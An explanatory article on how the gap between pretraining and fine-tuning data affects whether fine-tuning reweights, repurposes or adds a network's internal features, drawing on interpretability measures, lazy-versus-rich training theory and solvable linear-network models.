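# How the distance between pretraining and fine-tuning data affects what happens to a model's internal features

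## What it means for fine-tuning to rewrite a feature

Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained neural network on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next piece of a text well. This stage uses a large body of data and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues to adjust the weights using other material, such as sample conversations, medical records or requests that the model ought to refuse. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant or a classifier, and to suppress behaviour they consider dangerous.

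How much fine-tuning changes inside the network is less clear. A common hypothesis is that it depends on the distance between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning on data close to the pretraining data only changes how strongly the network uses its existing features, while fine-tuning on a distant task forces the network to repurpose them.

The hypothesis is plausible, partly because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that conclusive evidence was lacking even for the broader claim that fine-tuning mostly shifts existing capabilities instead of developing new ones. The question is hard to settle partly because "feature", "close" and "change" each have several meanings, and a result can support the hypothesis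 under one meaning and count against it under another.

"Fine-tuning" covers more than one procedure. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Parameter-efficient methods train only a small set of added weights. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, treat such methods as a separate class because a restricted update cannot express everything that a full one can.

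### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this vector, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually model each feature as a direction in the space. If two features are present, with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions d₁ and d₂, the activation vector is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, and each additional feature adds another such term.

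A feature is harder to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can interpret, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last. Under the first definition, the slightest adjustment to a network creates a new feature, and the hypothesis fails by definition. They rule such cases out mostly by intuition, since "cat" and "car" look like features to them and "cat + car" looks like a mixture.

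Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In one toy model of Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions. When the features are nearly always active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the others. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four of them, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. But when directions are this crowded, fine-tuning can hardly move one without changing the signal that the rest of the network receives along nearby ones.

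Describing a model's features as directions is an approximation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the strong claim that networks represent all their features as linear directions from the weak claim that they represent some of them this way. Days of the week are a known exception to the strong claim, because language models arrange them in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for current types of language models, but grants that directions describe many interpretable features well over a useful range. Most studies of fine-tuning rely on the weak claim, usually without stating it.

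### Reweighting, repurposing and learning something new

Suppose a help desk uses a small network to rank incoming messages, and one of the network's layers has two activations. The first feature is French, with strength x₁ = 1 for a message in French and 0 otherwise, and direction d₁ = (1, 0). The second is anger, with strength x₂ and direction d₂ = (0, 1). The next layer's weights, called the readout w, turn the activation h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ into a priority score w·h. After pretraining, w = (1, 0), so French messages score 1 and all others score 0. In the fine-tuning data, angry messages score 0.6 higher than before, so the target score is x₁ + 0.6x₂.

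One way to do this is to change only the readout, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6). An angry English message still has the activation (0, 1) but now scores 0.6, and an angry French one, with the activation (1, 1), scores 1.6. Neither direction has moved. This is reweighting, in which the network uses an existing feature more strongly and the feature still represents the same thing.

Training could instead leave the readout at (1, 0) and rotate the anger direction by about 37 degrees, from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8). The angry English message then has the activation (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.6, and the angry French one has (1.6, 0.8) and scores 1.6. Every message gets the same score as it would from reweighting, so you can't distinguish the two updates by their scores. But the first activation, which used to represent French, now represents French plus 0.6 times anger. This is repurposing, in which an existing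 feature comes to respond to something else. If another part of the network uses that activation to choose the language of the reply, reweighting doesn't affect the choice, but rotation gives the angry English message a value of 0.6, so the reply may well be in French.

Both updates work only if the network already represents anger. Suppose the new task is to find messages about refunds, and nothing in the two activations depends on whether a message mentions one. Then no change to the readout and no rotation of d₁ or d₂ can solve the task. Training has to change earlier weights so that refunds (x₃) get their own direction, d₃. Because d₁ and d₂ already take up both dimensions, d₃ must overlap with at least one of them. If d₃ is (0.6, 0.8), any readout that has not adapted will register a calm English refund request as 0.6 French and 0.8 angry. The common hypothesis is only about the old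 features, but learning a new one is a separate outcome that may or may not disturb them.

### Two notions of closeness

"Close to the pretraining data" most naturally refers to data distance, the difference between the two data sets as probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of new data P from old data Q is the sum of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible inputs x. If 1% of the pretraining texts and 50% of the fine-tuning texts are French, the divergence based only on whether a text is French is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. KL divergence is infinite if the new data contain anything that had probability zero in the old data. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, but it requires a definition of the distance between two texts.

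Feature overlap is a separate quantity that measures how much of the new task the network can express with the features it already has. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) write a model as f(x) = Σ cᵢφᵢ(x; θ), with features φᵢ that depend on the inner weights θ and a readout cᵢ. Freezing the features and retraining only the readout shows how much of the task those features can express. In the help desk example, the anger task has complete overlap and the refund task has none. If the target were 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₃, with x₂ and x₃ independent and equal in variance, the best readout would capture 64% of the target's variance.

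The messages are the same in all three cases, so the distance between the inputs is zero. Going from 1% French to 50% is a large shift in the data, but it doesn't require the features to do anything new. Tahir and colleagues prove that KL divergence and Wasserstein distance don't necessarily track how well transfer works. The hypothesis is therefore two hypotheses, one about data distance and one about feature overlap, and the second has a clearer mechanism.

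Neither quantity is easy to measure in a large model, because developers often keep pretraining data secret and nobody has a full list of a model's features. A practical stand-in is the model's loss on the new data before fine-tuning, which measures how badly it predicts them. For a language model, the average loss equals the entropy of the new data plus their KL divergence from the model's predictions. The entropy makes random digits look distant although they contain nothing to learn, and the KL divergence compares the new data with the model instead of with the pretraining data. The loss also doesn't measure feature overlap. Suppose the help desk has two new tasks, finding angry messages (target x₂) and finding messages about refunds (target x₃). If French, anger and refunds each occur independently in half of the messages, the pretrained score x₁ starts with a mean squared error of 0.5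 on both tasks. Changing the readout to (0, 1) eliminates the error on the first task, but no readout can separate refund messages from the rest.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show that, for ordinary training on squared error, the initial loss limits how far the weights can move. The distance they travel is at most 2·L·E·t, where E is the size of the model's initial error on the new data, t is training time and L limits how sharply outputs respond to weights. The weights of a model that already does well on the new data therefore cannot move far in a short run. Because this is only an upper bound, the weights may still move little when the initial error is large.

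### Instruments for measuring change

Researchers call any measured change in internal representations "feature drift". The table applies four measures of drift to the help-desk example, where French and anger again each appear in half of the messages, independently of each other. The last row adds a case in which the French and anger directions both rotate by 37 degrees and the readouts for the score and the reply language rotate with them, so the network's behavior doesn't change.

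| Update | Weight distance | CKA | Old French probe: correlation with French | Old dictionary's reading of an angry English message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout changes | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | anger 1 |
| Anger direction rotates | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 | French 0.6, anger 0.8 |
| Everything rotates together | 1.26 | 1 | 0.80 | French 0.6, anger 0.8 |

Weight distance, the length of the difference between the old and new weights, is the simplest measure and the least informative. It barely distinguishes reweighting from repurposing, and it is largest for the update that has no effect. Real networks show the same mismatch. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compares several checkpoints of a model for relational data. Two of them have similar weights, but one of those two has the most unusual late-layer activations of the whole set.

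Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations directly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, run the same inputs through two networks, collect the activations as matrices X and Y with one row per input, subtract the column means and compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the inputs that resemble each other in one network also do so in the other. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the activations leaves it unchanged. That is sensible if the later layers have rotated to match, as in the last row of the table. If they have not, the same rotation garbles everything they read, and the CKA of this layer is still 1.

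A low CKA score is definitive evidence that the relations between inputs have changed only in a narrow sense, although *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) treats it as definitive without that qualification. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving a single input's activation far enough pushes the score towards roughly one over the number of inputs, which is close to zero on a normal test set. They also lower it by shifting one class of inputs away from another while the same classifier still works equally well. CKA can also miss changes. In earlier work that they cite, removing low-variance parts of the activations hardly affected the score even when probing accuracy fell significantly. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) adds that two layers can have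 high CKA and encode different features. A high or low CKA score is therefore weak evidence about repurposing, although a consistent pattern across many tasks is stronger evidence than any single value.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. Probes have found single vectors for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, caution that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. After fine-tuning, the result also depends on whether the probe is retrained. Once the anger direction rotates, the old French probe (1, 0) also responds to anger, but a newly trained probe finds (1, −0.75) and recovers French perfectly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*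 (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it out. French still has the direction (1, 0), and only the vector that reads it out has changed. Studies that retrain their probes after fine-tuning will therefore tend to report that features survive, while studies that keep the old probes will tend to report drift.

Neither CKA nor probes identify which features a network has. Researchers try to do this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often build the dictionary on the pretrained model and then apply it to the fine-tuned model's activations, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The second paper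 defines a feature's drift as its mean activation after training minus its mean before, which seems to measure reweighting directly.

Using the old dictionary can mislead, as the last column of the table shows. When the anger direction rotates, the old dictionary registers more French, so a repurposed feature looks like a reweighted one. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, alters the basis of the representation and not just the activity of individual features. Dictionaries are also incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, and performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. They add that dictionaries built on pretraining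 text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those built on chat data have them. An old dictionary may therefore have no latents for what safety training adds.

A crosscoder addresses this by training one dictionary on both models at once. Each latent has a single activation strength but two directions, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. A latent counts as new if its base direction shrinks to length zero, and as shared if its two directions have similar lengths. Minder and colleagues found that the original training method can make latents look new when they aren't, in two ways. It can shrink a weak but real base direction to zero, or give the fine-tuned model its own latent for a concept that the base model expresses through other latents. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, most of the apparently new latents had one of these problems,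 and a different sparsity rule removed nearly all of them.

The opposite error is also possible. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that crosscoders overstate what two models share when their activations differ a lot. Those models have different architectures, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. If it does, the bias would be worst for distant tasks, where the hypothesis predicts the most change. Comparing lengths also misses rotation. The anger latent has length 1 before and after fine-tuning, so it counts as shared, and only the angle between its two directions shows that it has moved.

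Reverse fine-tuning tests behaviour instead of activations. It trains the fine-tuned model again on its earlier data and measures how quickly a seemingly lost ability returns. A quick return is consistent with a wrapper, a small change on top of an intact capability. But speed alone does not identify the mechanism, because undoing the new readout takes a movement of 0.60 and undoing the rotation takes one of 0.63, so the ability might return about equally fast in either case. The test also needs a comparison with a network that never had the ability, since some tasks are quick to learn from any starting point.

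Measuring drift accurately does not show whether the drift matters for performance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer changed. Separately, they approximated the effect of corrupting the connections between components to estimate which components drove performance. The layers that changed most were not the ones with the most important components.

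### Lazy and rich training

Theory offers a cleaner way to ask whether features move. For small changes to the weights θ, starting from pretrained weights θ₀, calculus gives the first-order approximation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how much the output for input x responds to each weight. It is evaluated at the starting weights θ₀ and stays fixed, so the approximate model is a linear regression on the gradient's entries. In the lazy regime, this approximation stays accurate throughout training, so the features hardly change. In the rich regime, it becomes inaccurate because the features, and the gradient with them, change to fit the task.

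In the help desk example, the first-order formula is inaccurate when both updates are large. Suppose they happen at once, moving the readout to (1, 0.6) and the anger direction to (0.6, 0.8). Anger then adds 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 to the score, but the formula gives 1.2 because it adds the two separate effects and ignores their interaction. With steps a tenth as large, the true value is 0.1188 and the formula gives 0.12, so the error is a hundred times smaller.

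The lazy and rich regimes correspond only loosely to reweighting and repurposing features, respectively. Inner weights may also change in the lazy regime, and in a large network, many tiny changes can add up to a sizeable change in output without noticeably turning any single direction. In the rich regime, a network may learn a new feature and leave its old ones unchanged.

Whether real fine-tuning is lazy remains disputed. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that the approximation did not always hold in earlier experiments. They enforce it with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards θ₀, so laziness is partly a choice made by whoever runs the training.

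### Confounders

Settings unrelated to the data also affect how far features move, which complicates every comparison between a near task and a distant one. The most obvious is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Boursier and Flammarion analyse a two-layer network that has to learn one new feature in addition to those from pretraining. If the readout learns much faster than the inner weights, and a spare neuron starts out very small, then in the limit the old features stay unchanged while that neuron turns towards the new one. If all layers learn at the same rate, training on the same data can substantially modify the old features.

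The number of training steps has a similar effect. The bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues allows ten times as much movement when training runs ten times as long, so a distant task could show more drift only because it took longer to learn.

The amount of data matters in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study simple networks in which the overall scale of the initial weights and their relative scale across layers shift fine-tuning between lazy and rich. With little pretraining data, the relative scale makes hardly any difference because pretraining has left too weak a signal to reuse, but it matters more as the data grow. Model size probably matters too, since Li and colleagues saw much larger shifts in attention patterns in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 7 billion.

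The training method also affects how much a model's representations change. *SliceFine* (2025) measures CKA before and after fine-tuning with updates of rank 1, 3, 5 and 7. On two tasks that ask whether sentences or questions mean the same thing, final-layer CKA stays high even at the larger ranks. On sentiment and grammaticality judgements, it falls as the rank grows, especially in the upper layers. Someone who tested only rank 1 would have seen a smaller difference between these tasks and might have attributed it to the data.

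## What solvable mathematical models show

In a large model, it is hard to vary the distance between two tasks while holding the learning rate, the amount of data and the initial weights fixed. This is easy in a linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear step between them, so the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Linear networks are too simple for practical work, but their layers interact enough during training to produce both lazy and rich learning, and theorists can calculate exactly the solution that training reaches.

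### Two tasks at an angle

In *Features are fate*, Tahir and colleagues use inputs x that are lists of d independent random numbers. The correct output is s·x in the source task and t·x in the target task. The vectors s and t both have length 1, and the angle between them is θ, so s·t = cos θ. From here on, θ means this angle, not the network's weights. Pretraining has unlimited data and learns s exactly. Fine-tuning has n examples, or γ = n/d examples per dimension.

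Take a network with a single layer of weights w. On each example, the gradient of the squared error is the input x multiplied by a number, so every training step adds some multiple of the training inputs to w. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, these inputs span only part of the space. Let P be the projection onto that part. Outside it, w never moves and keeps its pretrained value. Inside it, training continues until every example is fitted, which makes w agree with t there. The result is

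w = Pt + (I − P)s.

The error on new inputs is the squared length of w − t, which is the part of s − t that the training inputs don't reach. Random inputs miss a fraction 1 − γ of any fixed vector's squared length on average, and the squared length of s − t is 2 − 2cos θ. Fine-tuning therefore has an expected error of (1 − γ)(2 − 2cos θ). A network trained from scratch starts with weights near zero instead of s, so its error is 1 − γ. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from pretraining:

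gain = (γ − 1)(1 − 2cos θ), for γ ≤ 1.

With half an example per dimension (γ = 0.5), training from scratch has an error of 0.5. If cos θ = 0.8, fine-tuning has an error of 0.2, which is 0.3 lower than training from scratch. If cos θ = 0.3, its error is 0.7, which is 0.2 higher. Pretraining neither helps nor hurts when θ is 60 degrees, however many examples there are. Above one example per dimension, pretraining makes no difference at any angle, because the data then determine the solution in every direction and nothing of the pretrained solution remains.

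*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson) gives this single-layer argument and extends it to deep linear networks, where the later layers can rescale the part that the data don't reach. The rescaling factor is 1 when s and t have equal length and the labels contain no noise, so the numbers above hold at any depth. When the lengths differ, depth matters a lot. If t points the same way as s but is twice as long, a single layer at γ = 0.5 has an error of 0.5, while an infinitely deep network gets the task right from one example.

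### How far the feature turns

If the initial weights are tiny, pretraining leaves the deep network with only one feature, s·x, in its hidden layers. Fine-tuning then turns this feature's direction from s towards t. By the solution above, the cosine between the old and new directions is 1 − γ(1 − cos θ).

| At γ = 0.5, no label noise | cos θ = 0.8 | cos θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error from scratch | 0.50 | 0.50 |
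| Error after fine-tuning every layer | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Error after retraining only the readout | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Turn of the feature in full fine-tuning | 26° | 49° |

The common hypothesis is partly right about this network, since the more distant task turns the feature further. But there is no threshold below which fine-tuning only reweights the feature. Any target that differs in direction from the source turns it somewhat, and more data turn it further. With 0.1 examples per dimension, the distant task turns the feature by only 22 degrees, less than the near task does with 0.5. An experimenter who gave the two tasks different amounts of data could therefore wrongly conclude that the near task turns the feature further.

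Retraining only the readout reweights existing features without changing them. With a single feature, it can only rescale s·x or flip its sign, so its error never falls below sin²θ, the share of the target that the feature does not capture. Retraining only the readout is still the best choice when data are very scarce. It beats full fine-tuning below 0.1 examples per dimension for the near task and below 0.35 for the distant one.

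Tahir and colleagues also tested frozen features in a nonlinear network. They built a target function from 100 artificial neurons, removed some of them to make the source function, and pretrained a network of 1,000 neurons on the source. The more neurons they had removed, the higher the error after they retrained only the readout. This agrees with the linear result, but the test did not cover full fine-tuning, where features can change direction.

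### When distances between data sets mislead

The same model gives a simple case in which KL divergence fails to predict transfer. If the labels contain random noise of variance σ², the KL divergence between the two tasks is the squared length of s − t divided by 2σ². When the target is −s, the source function with its sign flipped, the divergence at σ = 0.2 is 50, ten times its value for the near task in the table. Yet the model can reuse the old feature and change only the sign of the readout. Multiplying −s by a large enough number makes the divergence arbitrarily large without requiring a new feature. More generally, Tahir and colleagues prove that for any source function, some target built from the same features is arbitrarily far away, whether the distance is KL or Wasserstein.

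This proves only that such cases exist, and the distances can still be useful. For vectors of equal length, the divergence is (1 − cos θ)/σ², so at a fixed noise level it rises with the angle and ranks the two tasks in the table correctly. It becomes unreliable when the tasks also differ in scale or noise. For example, halving σ quadruples the divergence but doesn't change the gain.

Full feature overlap isn't sufficient either. When cos θ = −1, the formula for full fine-tuning gives an error of 2.0 at γ = 0.5, four times the error of training from scratch. The network has the right feature but keeps the old sign in every direction that the data don't reach. Retraining only the readout would solve the task.

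A larger limitation is that the source and target tasks share one input distribution and differ only in the correct answers. When a developer fine-tunes a language model on medical records, the texts change too, which this model does not capture. Shachaf and colleagues partly address this by letting the target inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, the inputs had a variance of 1.5 in 50 dimensions and 0.3 in the rest. When s and t differed only in the 50 high-variance directions, fine-tuning removed the error with far fewer than 1,000 examples. It needed many more when they differed by the same amount in the other directions.

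They also checked this on handwritten digits, pretraining on one pair (such as 2 against 3) and fine-tuning on another. With 15 examples, an error bound that accounts for the variance of the inputs explained 89% of the variation in accuracy across task pairs, while the plain distance between the two solutions explained 68%. The input distribution matters because it determines which disagreements between the tasks the network can correct.

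### The same overlap with a different result

The loss of 0.2 at cos θ = 0.3 depends on how pretraining was done, as a second solvable model makes clear. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, analyse networks with infinitely many neurons per layer. Their pretrained linear network doesn't collapse to one feature. It still represents every input direction, but represents s more strongly than the others by an amount χ, which grows with the richness of pretraining. They then freeze the features and train a new readout that starts from an output of zero. With unlimited pretraining data, the error is

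(1 − γ)[1 − cos²θ · (2a − a²)], where a = χγ/(1 + χγ).

At χ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the error is 0.26 on the near task and 0.47 on the distant one, compared with 0.50 when training from scratch. A level of task overlap that hurt performance in the first model now helps slightly, because the network has kept the directions it needs and has no wrong predictions to carry over.

The guarantee does not hold when pretraining data are limited. The network then strengthens a noisy version of s, and fine-tuning can do worse than training from scratch. Lauditi and colleagues find that rich learning on the second task is often the better choice then, because it lets the network correct its features. Tahir and colleagues found a compatible result by changing pretraining instead. They made it lazier by penalising movement away from the initial weights, and when they tuned the penalty, the harm from a poorly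 matched source task disappeared.

### Choosing among old features

We can learn little from either model about a network that has many features but needs only some of them. Theorists study this case with diagonal linear networks, in which each input dimension has its own first-layer weight w and readout weight v. The dimension's effect on the output is the product vw. (Subtracting the product of a second pair of weights allows the effect to be negative or to start at zero.) The features are the input dimensions themselves. Training can strengthen or weaken them but can't change their directions, so these networks can't repurpose a feature. Theorists can use them to work out when fine-tuning favors an old feature over a new one.

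With fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent finds the one that minimises a certain penalty, even though the training objective doesn't include it. In this network's lazy regime, where the initial weights are large, the penalty is close to the sum of the squared effects, which favours solutions that use many dimensions. In its rich regime, where the initial weights are small, the penalty is close to the sum of the absolute effects, which favours solutions that use few.

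*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derives the penalty for a network that is pretrained and then has its readout reset. Using a dimension with a large pretrained weight incurs a small penalty that grows with the square of the dimension's effect, so the network is not biased toward using few such dimensions. Using a dimension that pretraining left unused incurs a large penalty that grows roughly in proportion to its effect. Lippl and Lindsey call the behavior between these extremes nested feature selection, in which the network is biased toward reusing old features and toward using only a few of them.

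In one test, a network had 1,000 input dimensions, of which 40 mattered in pretraining and only a subset of those 40 mattered in fine-tuning. With the weights at their original scale, the network needed almost as many examples for a small subset as for a large one. Shrinking all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning let it learn small subsets from fewer examples.

Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, did this without any shrinking. Features in these networks can also change direction, and Lippl and Lindsey tested target features that were similar but not identical to the old ones (cosine similarity of 0.9). Fine-tuning still beat training from scratch, so an old feature can be a useful starting point for a slightly different one. The advantage disappeared when the new features were much weaker than the old ones.

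### The price of a new feature

Anguita and colleagues generalise this penalty to initial weights of any size. Let c be the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. Let λ, between −1 and 1, be the relative scale of the layers, with negative values meaning that the first layer starts smaller than the readout. Let r be the scale at which the readout restarts before fine-tuning, and p the weight that pretraining gave to a dimension. Giving that dimension a weight of z in fine-tuning then costs

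q_k(z) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)],

k = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (p/c)²)) + r²]².

The pretrained weight p affects the penalty on a dimension only through k, and a larger k lowers that penalty. For example, with c = 0.001, λ = 0 and r = 0, giving an old dimension (p = 3.16) a weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.078, because √k is about 6.33. Giving a new dimension (p = 0) the same weight incurs a penalty of 2.95, about 38 times as much, because √k is 0.004.

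These penalties only matter when several solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well. If the old dimensions can't fit the data, the network will use a new one, however large the penalty. A larger penalty means that the network needs more examples before it stops relying on its old features.

The penalty also depends on settings unrelated to the task. The table repeats the calculation for other starting weights, with r = 0 throughout. The exponent describes how the penalty on the old dimension grows with its new weight. If the exponent is 2, doubling the weight quadruples the penalty, and if it is 1, doubling the weight doubles the penalty. The last column is the pretraining dependence, which is −1 if doubling the pretrained weight would halve the penalty and 0 if it would make no difference.

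| Weights before pretraining | Cost, old dimension | Cost, new dimension | Exponent, old dimension | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.001, λ = 0 | 0.078 | 2.95 | 1.98 | −0.98 |
| c = 0.001, λ = −0.99 | 1.59 | 5.26 | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| c = 1, λ = 0 | 0.058 | 0.123 | 1.99 | −0.69 |
| c = 100, λ = 0 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The source task, the target task and their overlap are the same in every row, but the penalty for using a new dimension rather than an old one is 38 times as large in the first row, about twice as large in the third and the same in the last. With c = 100, pretraining has learned its task perfectly, but fine-tuning behaves as though pretraining had never happened.

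### Four regimes and a trade-off

Anguita and colleagues divide this range of behaviour into four regimes:

- Lazy and dependent on pretraining: the network reuses old features and has no preference for using few of them. The first row of the table is close to this.
- Lazy and independent of pretraining: old and new features cost the same, and the network spreads its weight over many. This happens when c or r is very large, as in the last row.
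- Rich and independent of pretraining: the network looks for a small set of features and doesn't care whether they are old. It approaches this as λ falls towards −1 with r = 0.
- Rich and dependent on pretraining: the network prefers old features and also prefers few of them, as in the second row. This is nested feature selection.

Here, "rich" refers only to the preference for few features, which in these networks comes from feature learning, and not to a measured change in the features.

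No choice of initial weights gives both preferences in their strongest form. The exponent and the pretraining dependence always sum to between 1 and 2, so a network with an exponent of 1 must have a dependence of 0, and one with a dependence of −1 must have an exponent of 2. In the case Lippl and Lindsey had studied, with infinitesimal initial weights, the sum is exactly 1.

The best regime therefore depends on the task. In calculations and simulations where a tenth of the dimensions mattered in pretraining, the lazy, dependent regime needed the fewest examples when the new task used all the same dimensions. When the new task used none of them, the network did best close to the rich, independent regime. The intermediate regime worked best when the new task used a small part of them. A developer who knew the overlap could in principle choose the initial weights to suit it, but would have to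 do so before pretraining.

### A test on an image classifier

Both groups tested their theory on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They first trained the network to classify 98 of the classes, then fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Lippl and Lindsey multiplied all the weights by a constant between the two stages and found that constants below 1 improved accuracy.

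Anguita and colleagues repeated the design with 50 random splits of the classes, according to their main text (an appendix gives 30 random seeds per plot). They changed three things separately. Accuracy after fine-tuning improved when the early layers started at a smaller scale than usual, and fell when the whole network started at a larger scale. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped when the number of fine-tuning examples was intermediate. All three results go in the direction the theory predicts, although the results for different early-layer scales did not always follow the expected order.

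Both groups measured the dimensionality of the network's activations to see whether it was selecting from its old features. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the activations use. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares, so three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. A second measure, the effective number of shared dimensions, estimates how many directions two sets of activations have in common. If a network keeps only part of its old feature set, its participation ratio should fall after fine-tuning, and it should share nearly all of its remaining dimensions with the pretrained network. The last layer of ResNet-18 showed this pattern at the settings that improved accuracy.

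Repurposing can also produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence of selection than it looks. In the help desk example, rotating the anger direction towards French reduces the participation ratio from 2 to 1.47. The number of shared dimensions, calculated as CKA times the geometric mean of the two participation ratios, is also 1.47, so every remaining dimension counts as inherited even though one of the two features has changed its meaning. Changing only the readout leaves both measures at 2. The ResNet results therefore show that fine-tuning compressed the old representation, but not that the surviving features kept their meanings.

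Anguita and colleagues found the same benefit from small early layers with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the two new classes were photographs of house numbers. They also pretrained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic with remainders after division by 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning was noticeably harder when the new divisors shared no prime factor with the old ones. Smaller initial embeddings generally helped in the arithmetic task too.

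The effect of rescaling the weights depends on the architecture, however. Lippl and Lindsey found that Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, showed the pattern without rescaling and did worse when their weights were scaled up or down. The ResNet experiments also did not control how many features the two tasks shared, which is what the theory is about.

### From linear networks to large models

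One part of the mathematics of linear networks applies almost unchanged to nonlinear ones. In any network, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is built from the activations that enter the layer, so plain gradient descent can't change how the layer responds to directions that never occur in its fine-tuning inputs. For example, in a language model with separate input and output embeddings, a word that never appears in the fine-tuning data keeps its old input embedding. This protects old behaviour less in a deep nonlinear network than in a linear one, because changes in earlier layers alter what later layers receive. It is still a reason to expect old behaviour to survive on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

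The exact numbers don't apply to language models. The 60-degree threshold assumes random inputs and training until the error is zero, and the factor of 38 assumes that no two features share weights. The diagonal models also reset the readout before fine-tuning, whereas developers usually keep the pretrained output layer when they fine-tune a language model. None of the models has superposition, so a new feature never has to share a direction with an old one.

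In nonlinear networks, the results of fine-tuning can depend strongly on how pretraining went. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small Transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the data, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the same new task, calculating angles between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples combined cities from both groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

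The distance between pretraining and fine-tuning data was the same for all 278 models, so it can't explain the differences between them. Models whose weights moved less tended to generalise better (a correlation of −0.40). Most of the others also learned the training task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new examples of the same kind, but did so by reshaping their representations.

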